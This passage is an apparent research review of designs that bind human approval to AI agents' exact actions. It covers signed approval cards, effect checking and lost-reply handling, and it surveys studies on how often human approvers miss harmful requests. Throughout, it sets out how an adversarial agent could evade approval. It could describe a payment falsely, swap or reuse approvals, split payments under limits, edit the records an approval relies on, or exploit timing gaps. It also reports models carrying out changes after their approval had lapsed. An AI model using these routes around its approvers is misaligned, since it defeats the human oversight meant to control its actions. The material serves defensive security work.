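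Scope integrity makes an "always allow" button much safer. The clerk could approve "similar" payments to Northgate, defined as payments to the same account, up to a maximum amount, a limited number of times and before a fixed date. The phone would sign these limits along with the first payment. A payment to any other account would need a new approval.

The receipts provide the signed record that the audited runtimes lacked. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, describes a similar record that outsiders could rely on without trusting the company running the agent.

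### What the proof establishes

Tamarin is a program for analysing security protocols. A researcher describes the messages and the attacker's powers, then states a claim, called a lemma. Tamarin tries to prove the lemma for any number of sessions or to find an attack that breaks it. In the model of ASU, the agent chooses every call and every explanation, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin proved, among other things, that:

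- if a call runs, the approver's device signed that call's digest for that particular approval
- if a call runs, the approver had approved that same call beforehand
- each approval causes at most one execution
- an outsider who has only the public key accepts a receipt only if the device signed exactly what it contains
- a payment under a standing permission has the approved payee and stays within the approved maximum

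Some of these results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the approver decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. The second is that only the holder of the device can register a person's first passkey. The third is that the page that operates the passkey shows the card for the call that the phone is about to sign. A passkey signs whatever it receives without displaying it, so the page could otherwise show one call and have the phone sign another.

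The guarantee that an approval can be used only once depends on none of these hypotheses. The match between the signed call and the executed call depends only on the one about registering passkeys. The claim that the clerk *approved* what ran depends on all three. Protection against substitution therefore depends on fewer hypotheses than protection against misrepresentation.

Tamarin found an attack whenever any one hypothesis was removed. For example, if the clerk relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as a payment of 5 to a friend. The signature still covers the true payment, so the company would hold valid proof that the clerk approved it, even though the clerk thought it was the smaller payment to a friend.

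Tamarin gave the expected answer for all 53 lemmas across seven models. Some of the expected answers were attacks, because some of the models describe deliberately weaker designs. In one of these designs, the agent writes the card. Tamarin proved that the device had signed the executed call but disproved the lemma that the person had approved it.

The proof covers a simplified model, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of code. The model assumes that different calls always produce different cards, which the researchers checked in the code with automated tests. The model leaves out expiry times, and the proof doesn't cover free text that a standing permission lets the agent change.

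### Attacks after the approval

Kodathala and colleagues built nine approval designs as settings of the same gateway so that each comparison would isolate the effect of a missing safeguard. A scripted agent tried 28 attack variants in 27,108 trials. An attack counted as successful only if its effect appeared in the records of the simulated bank, mail server or file system.

Four of the attacks happened after the approval. The agent swapped the arguments, reused an approval, applied a permission to a new recipient, or redirected a link. All four succeeded every time against an approval that covered a whole run or session, and failed every time against ASU. Swapping the arguments also succeeded every time against a one-time code like those from an authenticator app, because such a code isn't tied to a particular call.

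The researchers expected this result, since an approval tied to one call can't be valid for another. The trials mainly provide evidence that the gateway works as designed. The proof had already supported the soundness of the design.

### When the agent describes the action falsely

Tying the approval to the exact action can't help when a person approves the wrong action in the first place. A test of this replayed 609 pairs of user requests and hostile instructions from AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In each pair, the agent requested the hostile action while claiming to carry out the user's request.

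When the approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded, even though the gateway had tied each approval to the exact call. The success rate fell to 3% when trusted code produced the card shown to the approver, and in the banking tasks it fell from 67% to zero. The attacks that still worked used actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

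The approver in this test was a program that compared everything on the card with what the user's task required. Its results are a best case because it had the correct answer and checked every card equally thoroughly. Another simulated approver accepted the agent's explanation as true whenever it was visible. With that approver, 54% of attacks succeeded with either card, and removing the explanation from the trusted card cut this to 5%. A company that expects its staff to skim should probably leave the explanation out, although a clerk may then have to look up why a payment is necessary.

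Showing the approver only part of the call also lets more attacks through. A card with just the payee and the amount, much like dynamic linking in payments, let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. An injected email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient, and the shorter card shows neither. These figures come from a third simulated approver, which overlooks some differences, and from an agent that described its actions honestly.

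No people took part in any of these experiments. The researchers chose the simulated approvers' error rates. For example, they assumed an approver would miss a change in the first part of an email address 20% of the time. The results compare designs under such assumptions, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own clerk would notice a false description.

### Language models as approvers

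The researchers tested the cards on language models, which some agent products already use instead of people to approve actions. The test used 15 recent models from nine companies, with 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked a little suspicious, such as a large payment the user had asked for.

The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted card. Every model improved, and the lowest refusal rate with the card was 90%. In one test, the agent tried to email a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in an outsider. All 15 models approved this based on the agent's description, with one explaining that "The action matches the user's request exactly", but they all refused when they saw the card, which named both recipients.

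Some of the harmful descriptions gave the models no way to detect the harm. One matched the description of a harmless request character for character, so no approver could have told them apart. The card helped least when the change was visible but plausible, such as two swapped digits in an account number, and the models refused 88% of those requests. A clerk who checks Northgate's account number against the invoice faces the same difficulty, and ASU helps by flagging accounts that the company has never paid before.

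The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. Much of this happened because the researchers, to avoid using real content, had put placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" where a message would normally be. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder as the reason. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. A fuller card will still tend to cause some extra refusals, because it gives an approver more to object to.

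### The second device made no measurable difference

ASU is somewhat inconvenient because it uses the clerk's phone, so the researchers also tested a trusted card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The card matched ASU's performance in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones.

The three differences came from standing permissions, which only ASU offered in these tests. When the agent tried to reach a new recipient, a standing permission reduced attack success from 20% to zero with a fairly careful simulated approver. With a careless one, it raised attack success from 30% to 70%, because approving a bad permission also approves its later uses.

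The null result arose because the experiments never let the agent take over the screen of its own machine, so a card shown there was as trustworthy as one on a phone. A coding agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer might be able to alter what the programmer sees or answer the prompt itself. The reasons to use a phone are that possibility and the signature that outsiders can verify.

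### Four similar designs

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest design to ASU, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, for actions that require a password, key or other secret. Here too, a passkey signs the digest of one operation in standard form. The operation specifies what may happen, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it can be used. The user's own device produces the text.

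SUDP protects the secret differently. The tap that approves the operation also releases a key that the *custodian*, the component that stores the encrypted secret, needs in order to use the secret. An attacker who copied the custodian's storage would therefore get nothing usable, but one who controlled the custodian during a payment could still take the secret unless special hardware protected it. ASU's gateway always holds working credentials, so an attacker who took it over could pay without any approval. Yu and colleagues give written proofs and leave machine-checked ones to future work. Their experiments measured only speed, and the protocol added less than a millisecond to each call.

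Microsoft's ADR 0030, a design from June 2026, ties each approval to a digest of the whole action, allows each approval to be used only once, and doesn't accept a language model's opinion in place of a person's approval. The application using it has to produce the display, and the approver doesn't sign the action. Kodathala and colleagues attacked the implementation and found that it rejected calls changed after approval. They rated it the strongest outside design they had tested.

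In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), specified in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the checkout details. The shopper then signs two *mandates*, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and a digest ties both to that checkout. The shopper reads and signs them on a screen called the Trusted Surface, which must run on predictable code without a language model.

All this applies when the shopper is present. An absent shopper approves limits in advance, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The agent may choose any purchase within those limits, so there is no single approved action to replace.

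AP2's code rejected all the binding attacks that Kodathala and colleagues ran, but they found two weaknesses outside that code. First, the sample card showed the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the mandate covered the payee's identifier, so two different payees could look the same on the card. Second, a budget limited total spending only if the company using AP2 kept track of earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments could each fit the budget but together exceed it. AP2 forbids agents from reusing a shopper's advance approval unless the previous attempt was rejected, but an adversarial agent would ignore that rule, so the merchant or payment provider has to enforce it.

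*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines a property for coding agents called *Consent Integrity*. It requires a *mediator*, a component outside the agent, to observe the real action and describe it to the person. The description must include every fact that matters for security, even if the agent has disguised the command. It must reach the person through a channel where the agent can't display anything or answer the request. No other action may run under the same approval.

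Weng built a prototype of the analysis, the description and the binding, and it blocked all three swapped actions in a small test. The prototype assumes that every action passes through the mediator and that the agent can't interfere with the prompt.

| Design | What the approval covers | Who produces the text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | One complete call, or a call plus a standing permission | The gateway | Machine-checked proof, attacks, simulated approvers and language models |
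| SUDP | One operation that uses a secret, with its expiry and number of uses | The user's own device | Written proofs and speed tests |
| ADR 0030 | One complete action | The application that uses it | Outside tests of the implementation |
| AP2 | One checkout and its payment, or a set of limits if the shopper is absent | The Trusted Surface | Outside tests of the sample code |
| Consent Integrity | The exact action that the mediator observes | The mediator | A partial prototype |

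### When the standard form leaves something out

A digest protects only the fields that go into it. Suppose the company's standard form included the account and the number 1,840 but not the currency. An agent could get approval for pounds and then pay in Kuwaiti dinars, which are worth more, without changing the digest. Yu and colleagues therefore require, as a precondition of their proof, that the signed operation include every field that affects what happens. They also warn about ambiguous encodings, in which two different operations produce the same data and so get the same digest, even if the digest function is perfect.

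ASU reduces this risk by giving each tool a fixed list of arguments. The gateway rejects a call with an unknown argument and allows only one amount and one currency per call. A tool without such a list always needs approval, and the card shows the approver a warning. But someone still has to write each list correctly.

Microsoft's implementation writes some decimal numbers in its own programming language's style, so three of the five numbers that Kodathala and colleagues tried would have a different digest in software written in another language. This mistake is safe because it only makes the system refuse a valid approval.

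Computer commands are much harder to put into a complete form than payments, because their text may not reveal what they do. Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 ways of abusing ordinary programs, taken from a public catalogue. The prototype flagged 90% and let 10% through without human approval. It also labelled 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use "uninspectable", mostly because the program wasn't on its list of trusted tools.

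These two failures are hard to fix together, because a longer list of trusted tools would reduce the warnings, but every abuse that got through used a tool already on the list. When a command can't be inspected, binding still ensures that the approved command is the one that runs, but the approver doesn't know what it will do.

### Routes around the gateway

An agent can bypass the gateway if it has another way to act. For example, if the company's banking password is also in a file the agent can read, the agent can log in and pay directly. *Faramesh* (2026), a design by Amjad Fatmi for controlling what agents execute, requires every action with outside effects to pass through one boundary, and blocks the action if any part of the boundary fails. But the runc flaws showed that even careful engineers can miss a route. SUDP helps by keeping secrets away from the agent, though only for actions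 that need a secret the user has registered.

The company's policy can also let an agent avoid approval. If payments under £100 don't need approval, an agent could split a large payment into small ones. In the experiments, this always worked without a limit on the total and never worked with one. In another attack, which worked against every design, the agent wrote to its own memory and claimed that the user had asked for it, and the policy accepted the claim without verification. The company should base its rules on facts the gateway can verify, such as the amount or whether the company has paid the account before.

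### A true description of a harmful action

An agent could also propose the payment it wants from the start, without substituting anything after approval. Suppose it alters the copy of Northgate's invoice that the clerk will check against, then proposes a payment to the account on that copy. The card accurately shows the proposed amount and account, the clerk finds that both match the invoice, and the gateway pays exactly what the clerk approved. Yu and colleagues list this among the limits of their protocol. ASU would flag an account that the company had never paid, which gives the clerk a reason to call Northgate on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

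## What if the action stays the same but its effects change?

Even if a gateway runs exactly the call that the clerk approved, the call can do things the clerk never approved. In Wang's test of an approved command to save code changes, the project's own script added an unintended edit in 9 of 20 runs. *Matoi* (2026) describes a customer-support operation that issues a refund, fetches a document and sends a notification. If somebody changes the operation's settings so that it also exports data, its name and the digest of the call stay the same.

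A system can catch this kind of change by rechecking the relevant facts just before the action runs, or by inspecting what the action did before making the result permanent.

### Agents that act on old information

*Mind the Gap* introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks adapted from AgentDojo. The researchers read the reference solution for each task and looked for a tool call that reads something, such as a calendar, followed by another that relies on it staying the same. They found this opportunity for attack in 56 of the 66, but the count doesn't show how many attacks would succeed.

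They then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o, by now an old model:

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools recognized 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Merging two tools into one removed the time the model spent thinking between the calls.

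With all three in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap between check and use fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. (The 12% is far below 55 out of 66, perhaps because it counts only the vulnerabilities that the monitor detected.)

The shorter gap would prevent many accidents, but the Unix attacks showed that an attacker who can time a change may still exploit it. The merged tools weren't strictly atomic, since their two steps happened 0.08 seconds apart. Merging tools also can't remove the wait for a person's approval.

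### Web pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues tested their ten browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout, so that a subscription pop-up appeared where the agent was about to click. Others changed a value. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a plane ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while it was planning. In the remaining cases, something expired, such as a one-time password.

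Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three handled the layout changes because they identified a button by its place in the page's code, not its position on the screen, but they failed every case in which a value changed or something expired. An agent with a fixed reference to the right button can still click it after a change has made the click a bad idea.

Jiang and colleagues then built a defence that watches the page while the agent plans, checks for relevant changes just before the click, and cancels the click if it finds any. They added it to one of the agents, where it prevented every failure in ten runs of each case and took less than 0.05 seconds per step. Instructing the agent to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

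The defence left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, because browsers have no operation that checks a page and clicks on it in one step. Jiang and colleagues estimated how easily a hostile website could use that gap. Suppose planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the gap lasts w seconds. If the website has to choose in advance when to change the page, its chance of hitting the gap is at most

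w / (b − a).

Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds, so the limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the website always changed the page at the same moment, and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed it at a random moment.

That estimate depends on the website having no information about when the agent will finish planning. An adversarial agent would have that information because it decides when to act. Both this study and *Mind the Gap* assume an honest agent and an outside cause for the change, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often an agent could succeed by arranging the change itself.

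Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers close the gap by letting an agent submit a click with a condition, such as a digest of the relevant part of the page. The browser would click only if the condition still held, as in a database version check.

### When the approval itself has lapsed

A version check on the supplier record can pass even though the approval is no longer valid. Suppose a manager withdraws approval for the Northgate payment while the payment is pending. The invoice and the account haven't changed, so a check on those records still passes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that the component that makes an effect permanent should confirm, in the same atomic step, that the approval is still in force.

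Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product executed. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a later change. In one of these, someone could rewrite a script after a user had approved running it. In another, a pending action went ahead after the operator had tightened the rules.

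Checking each fact separately isn't enough. Suppose a clerk approves the payment when the invoice record is at version 7. The record moves to version 8, and a second clerk approves that version but then withdraws the approval. A careless system might look for an approval that is still in force and find the first clerk's, then look for one that matches the current version and find the second clerk's. Both checks pass, yet nobody currently approves paying version 8. Santos-Grueiro's design prevents this by requiring one approval to satisfy every condition, and machine-checked proofs support it.

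A further difficulty arises when the approval and the payment belong to different systems, because no single database transaction covers both. The approval system can then issue a reservation that works once, for one exact effect, and expires after a time τ. If each system's clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can happen up to

τ + 2ε

after the approval system issued the reservation. With a lifetime of 60 seconds and clocks accurate to one second, a payment could still go out 62 seconds later, even if the manager withdrew the approval in the meantime. A company that needs immediate withdrawal would have to coordinate the two systems more closely. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), which rechecks the live state before it carries out an agent's recovery plan, likewise gives no automatic guarantee for transactions spread across several systems or for writes by outsiders.

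Strict checks also refuse some harmless actions, as with Northgate's corrected phone number. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes one remedy, a design called ATR, which distinguishes a new version number from a change that conflicts with the decision.

Agents can't be relied on to do these checks themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which they were allowed to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions lapsed. Without any signal of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Much of this wasn't disobedience, because in many runs the agent had no way to see the lapse. When the agents received a notice, the counts fell to one and zero. Notices therefore help honest agents, but an adversarial agent could ignore them, so the enforcement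 point has to do the checks.

### How EffectMatch inspects a result before saving it

Rechecking the facts doesn't reveal what a call will do. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces EffectMatch, which compares the changes an action actually makes with the changes someone approved.

In the paper's main example, an application approves changing the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". But the database has a *trigger*, an instruction that runs automatically whenever a certain table changes, and this one creates a notification. The agent's command is correct and the database reports success, yet the command has also caused a change that nobody approved.

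EffectMatch would handle the invoice as follows:

1. The application states the approved outcome, which is that invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else changes.
2. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current revision of the task's state and to one *occurrence*, meaning a single execution. If somebody blocks the supplier after the approval, the state no longer matches and the approval lapses.
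3. It examines the database's live configuration for every route by which the command could cause a lasting change. If it can neither observe nor block one of them, it refuses to continue.
4. It marks the occurrence as used and runs the command inside an open transaction, so that nothing is permanent yet.
5. It makes any postponed triggers run immediately, then collects a record of every write.
6. It compares those writes with the approved outcome.
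7. If they match, it checks the configuration and the pending changes once more and commits the transaction. If they don't, it rolls everything back.

In the example, EffectMatch finds the extra notification and rolls back both changes, leaving the invoice "pending" and removing the notification. It also saves its decision so that later tasks don't proceed as if the invoice had been paid, even if the program that ran the command has stopped.

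In symbols, let A be the collection of approved changes and E the collection of changes the action made. Both keep repeats, so two identical notifications count as two. Here

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification about 4711}.

EffectMatch has three possible verdicts:

- *Exact* means that E is complete and E = A.
- *Diverged* means that E is complete and E ≠ A.
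- *Indeterminate* means that EffectMatch can't establish whether E is complete.

The invoice is a case of divergence. EffectMatch requires E to equal A, which is stricter than Wang's test, where the effects only have to stay within what the approval permits. EffectMatch therefore also catches changes that should have happened but didn't. The third verdict keeps the system from treating missing evidence as proof that nothing else happened.

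### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved outcomes for 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks by hand, from the users' requests and the initial data. They then introduced four kinds of fault. Omitting a write, altering a value and changing an unrelated field each produced a wrong result in all 12 tasks. Repeating a write did so in only three, which makes 39 harmful combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions. It saved the correct result in every run without a fault and in every run where the repeated write made no difference.

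In one of these tasks, a customer wanted to cancel the part of an order that hadn't shipped, a phone case costing 35. The faulty version cancelled the right item but refunded 36. A "cancel order" log entry would have looked correct, and only comparing the values revealed the error.

In a larger test of 206 tasks, with three runs of each, Zhang and colleagues compared EffectMatch with running the tools directly and with a simpler safeguard that discarded the changes if any tool reported an error.

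| Result | Direct | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final state, no fault | 618 of 618 | 597 of 618 | 618 of 618 |
| Wrong result saved after an omitted write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong result saved after a repeated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

The larger test is weaker evidence than the smaller one because its approved outcomes came from earlier runs without faults, which gave EffectMatch a known correct outcome to compare with. The table shows that EffectMatch reliably enforces a correct outcome, but not that a company could specify one for each of the 206 tasks.

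In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, although one case in each pair had a hidden harmful effect. When asked to approve or withhold each action, GPT-5.6 Sol approved eight pairs and withheld 30, so it let through eight harmful actions and blocked 30 harmless ones. No approver could have done better overall with the same information, because an approver who allows x of the harmless actions can stop at most 38 − x of the harmful ones. This limit also applies to human approvers, however careful they are. EffectMatch, which checked the results, allowed all 38 harmless actions and stopped all 38 harmful ones.

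EffectMatch's checks typically added about a millisecond on 18 of the business tasks. Examining the configuration of a real database raised the time for one operation from 13 milliseconds to 29. EffectMatch locks the relevant tables while it works, but other users should wait only milliseconds.

Coverage is a bigger limitation. The researchers supported only three of the 21 database tasks in one public collection. Some of the others would have needed extra setup or business rules, and several asked the agent to create the functions, triggers or permissions that make later effects hard to predict.

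### Who states the approved outcome?

All of this depends on A being correct. Zhang and colleagues require the task's owner or the application to supply it. If the agent derived A from its own call, it could list a payment to the wrong account as the approved outcome, and E would match A.

Even honest people can find it hard to say what A should be. In one database task, the detailed instructions implied that the company should end up with nine employees, but the last sentence gave the number as ten. The researchers settled on nine. A company might save work by letting a model draft the outcomes, but a person would then have to check them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed that whoever wrote the rules was honest.

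An adversarial agent may not need to write A if it can edit the data the application uses to calculate it. Suppose the agent changes Northgate's account number on Monday and proposes the payment on Tuesday. The application looks up the account, finds the number the agent entered, and approves a payment to it. The agent's call then pays that account. E equals A, the supplier record hasn't changed since the approval, and EffectMatch would return "exact". To prevent this, the application has to take the account number from a source the agent can't write to, such as a record that somebody verified with Northgate by phone.

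### Who observes the result?

E must also come from a source the agent can't influence. EffectMatch takes it from the database's record of writes, not from the agent's report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies the same principle in a design that shows approvers an action's consequences. A trusted recorder captures the calls the agent actually makes, and a tracker traces each piece of data to its origin. If the rule for a report is "summary totals only", the system checks what data went into the report as well as who will receive it.

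An agent with administrator rights could undermine the observer. Zhang and colleagues tested changing permissions after EffectMatch had run the command but before it committed the transaction. EffectMatch refused all 20 attempts with its final configuration check and accepted all 20 without it. But the researchers still assume that certain administrative settings don't change during the operation. Coding agents often have full control of a test database, so EffectMatch could give little assurance there unless somebody first took those rights away.

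EffectMatch can compare only the number and type of writes to each table, or also their values. With the coarser setting, two imports of 200 customers look identical even if one contains a wrong name. An adversarial agent could exploit this by making the approved number of writes with different contents, so payments need the finer setting.

Some effects also happen later. Suppose the company runs a separate program every night that emails a receipt for each invoice marked "paid". EffectMatch would correctly approve the change to "paid", but the program would send the email hours later. Zhang and colleagues treat such work as part of the original action only if somebody has registered it in advance. An agent that knew about the nightly program could choose an innocent-looking change because of what the program would do with it.

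The design permits these weaknesses, but no agent has exploited them in a test. Zhang and colleagues introduced the faults themselves, and the agents in their live trials were trying to complete the tasks correctly.

### Emails and payments that nobody can undo

A rollback cannot recall an email or a payment, so EffectMatch handles outside services according to how much control they allow. If a service accepts drafts, EffectMatch can inspect the draft before publishing it. If EffectMatch controls a gateway that all requests to a service pass through, it can build the request from the approved outcome, so the agent cannot add anything. With other services, it can restrict the requests it sends and inspect the available evidence afterwards. If that evidence shows a wrong result, EffectMatch stops later tasks, but this does not undo the damage.

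In a test on GitHub, the system read back a record after each of 40 updates and detected every time that someone else had changed the title. It blocked the next step but didn't undo the change or identify who made it.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) focuses on effects of this kind. Its example is a reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. Before sending the email, the system reloads the approved request and checks it against the current state of the *provider*, the outside service that will carry it out. If the approval depends on something that can change, the provider must accept and enforce a condition such as "only if this record is still at version 7". The provider then makes the last check as part of the operation itself, which leaves no gap between the check and execution.

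AID-Guard also deals with lost replies. Suppose the company sends the £1,840 to Northgate, but the connection fails before the payment service confirms it. If the company tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment failed and asks the clerk for a new approval, the original request may still go through. An adversarial agent could exploit this by causing the connection to fail and then requesting a new approval.

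AID-Guard gives each approved payment one *reservation* and guarantees, for suitable providers, that

number of payments per reservation ≤ 1.

After a lost reply, AID-Guard checks with the provider whether the payment went through. If it did, AID-Guard records that and stops. If not, the provider must permanently cancel the original request before AID-Guard may issue one replacement under the same reservation. If the provider can't confirm either outcome, AID-Guard sends nothing more until a member of staff or other reliable evidence establishes what happened. Northgate might have to wait for its money. An agent that could keep breaking the connection could delay payments, but it couldn't turn one approval into two payments.

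Tong and colleagues tested this with Stripe, a payment service, in its test mode. All 210 basic trials gave the expected result. In 30 more trials, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation won every time and no duplicate payment occurred, though 30 trials can't rule out a different result under rarer timing. Ten test sequences with Resend, an email service, also produced no duplicates. Resend recognizes repeated requests by their identifiers, which it keeps for only 24 hours, so this doesn't protect against duplicates sent later.

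Tong and colleagues tested a fully hostile proposer, which the other studies in this section did not. They submitted 44 attacks directly, as an agent under an attacker's complete control could. All 44 caused harm without protection. AID-Guard blocked every one and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests. In a separate test, it blocked 20 attacks that came after the system had accepted a request, including some in which the provider's state changed just before execution.

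The 44 attacks were fixed sequences of calls, and the researchers took the approved calls from the benchmark's own solutions. AID-Guard therefore started with correct approvals, as EffectMatch did. Its guarantee doesn't cover bad rules or routes to the provider that the company forgot to list. An agent that changed Northgate's account number before anyone approved the payment could still succeed, unless the company's rules required the number to come from a verified source.

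AID-Guard was also slow and strict. A typical protected operation took 6.8 seconds, up from 2.9 without protection. When each call had to match its approval exactly, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks, down from 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. Most of DeepSeek's extra failures came from using an approved tool with different arguments. In a later run, Tong and colleagues let the agents vary some arguments and use each permission up to three times. DeepSeek then completed 22 tasks, compared with 12 under the strict rule in the same run, and no attack succeeded under either rule. A company that approves a whole plan in advance would run into such mismatches, but a clerk who approves each payment as the agent proposes it should mostly avoid them.

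Another way to limit irreversible mistakes is to delay everything that leaves the company. *Mnemosyne* (2026) holds outside effects in a waiting list, called an *outbox*, until the system has committed and logged its internal changes. That way, the company wouldn't email Northgate about a payment that its database then rolled back. However, the outbox adds another delay, so the final check has to happen when a message leaves the outbox rather than when it enters.

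For emails, that check has to cover everyone who will receive the message. If the clerk approves a message to "the suppliers list", an agent that can edit the list could add an outsider while the message waits to be sent. To prevent this, the system could look up every address on the list before it asks the clerk, show the clerk the addresses, and send the message only to those addresses.

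## How reliable is the human who approves?

Binding does not prevent a payment to the wrong account if the clerk reads an accurate description and still approves it. Several studies from 2026 measured how often people catch harmful requests. The results are discouraging, though none of the studies tested people in conditions much like a clerk's ordinary day.

### How often people miss a harmful request

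The largest set of results comes from a browser game in which players supervise an AI coding agent and approve or deny its commands under time pressure. Some commands are routine, while others would destroy files or expose passwords. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, in which the average player missed one threat in three.

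Players missed 12% of the plainly destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as by reading stored credentials. The command they missed most often ran an innocently named script from the project itself. About 65% approved it, even though the game showed the script's contents just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outsider. Players missed the three commands of this type 53% of the time, compared with 28% for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code.

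A player can catch every threat by blocking every command. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players also blocked a routine command for deleting old build files 45% of the time.

The players chose to take part, knew it was a test, and had to hurry. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than an approver would see at work. Time pressure probably made players less accurate, while expecting threats probably made them more accurate. The game is therefore better for comparing kinds of threat than for predicting an approver's error rate.

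Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people would refuse a rare dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why a model would now approve most actions instead of the user.

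The results of two smaller studies fall between these. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

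| Study | Approvers | Harmful requests | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About 67% |
| Yan | 34 people who decided on every action | 39% | 60% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |

People did worst in the study where harmful requests were rarest, and real harmful requests are probably rare too. But the studies differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the poor result to rarity alone. Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of the participants who decided on every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want.

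### Why a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Either rate could result from users approving prompts without reading them, or from careful users reviewing actions that are nearly all safe.

Suppose a fraction d of requests are harmful. If an approver refuses a share c of the harmful requests and a share f of the harmless ones, the acceptance rate is

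1 − dc − (1 − d)f.

We can learn almost nothing about c, the number that matters for security, from the acceptance rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect approver accepts 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them accepts 100%. A person who accepts 97% refuses more requests than the perfect approver.

Anthropic supports its suspicion by pointing out that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. A user might reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas there is little to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder.

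Developers vary in how carefully they review requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Someone who saves their attention for those requests could have a very high acceptance rate without being careless, but an adversarial agent would try to make its request look routine. About a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and people probably underreport this.

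Acceptance rates also leave out actions that nobody was asked to approve. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those, and prompts that didn't explain a command's effects contributed to 31.

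Users can still oversee an agent after turning off approval prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who let the agent run but interrupt when something looks wrong. That can work well for code, because a developer can restore an earlier version, but a payment may already have gone through by the time a clerk interrupts.

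### Habituation and automation bias

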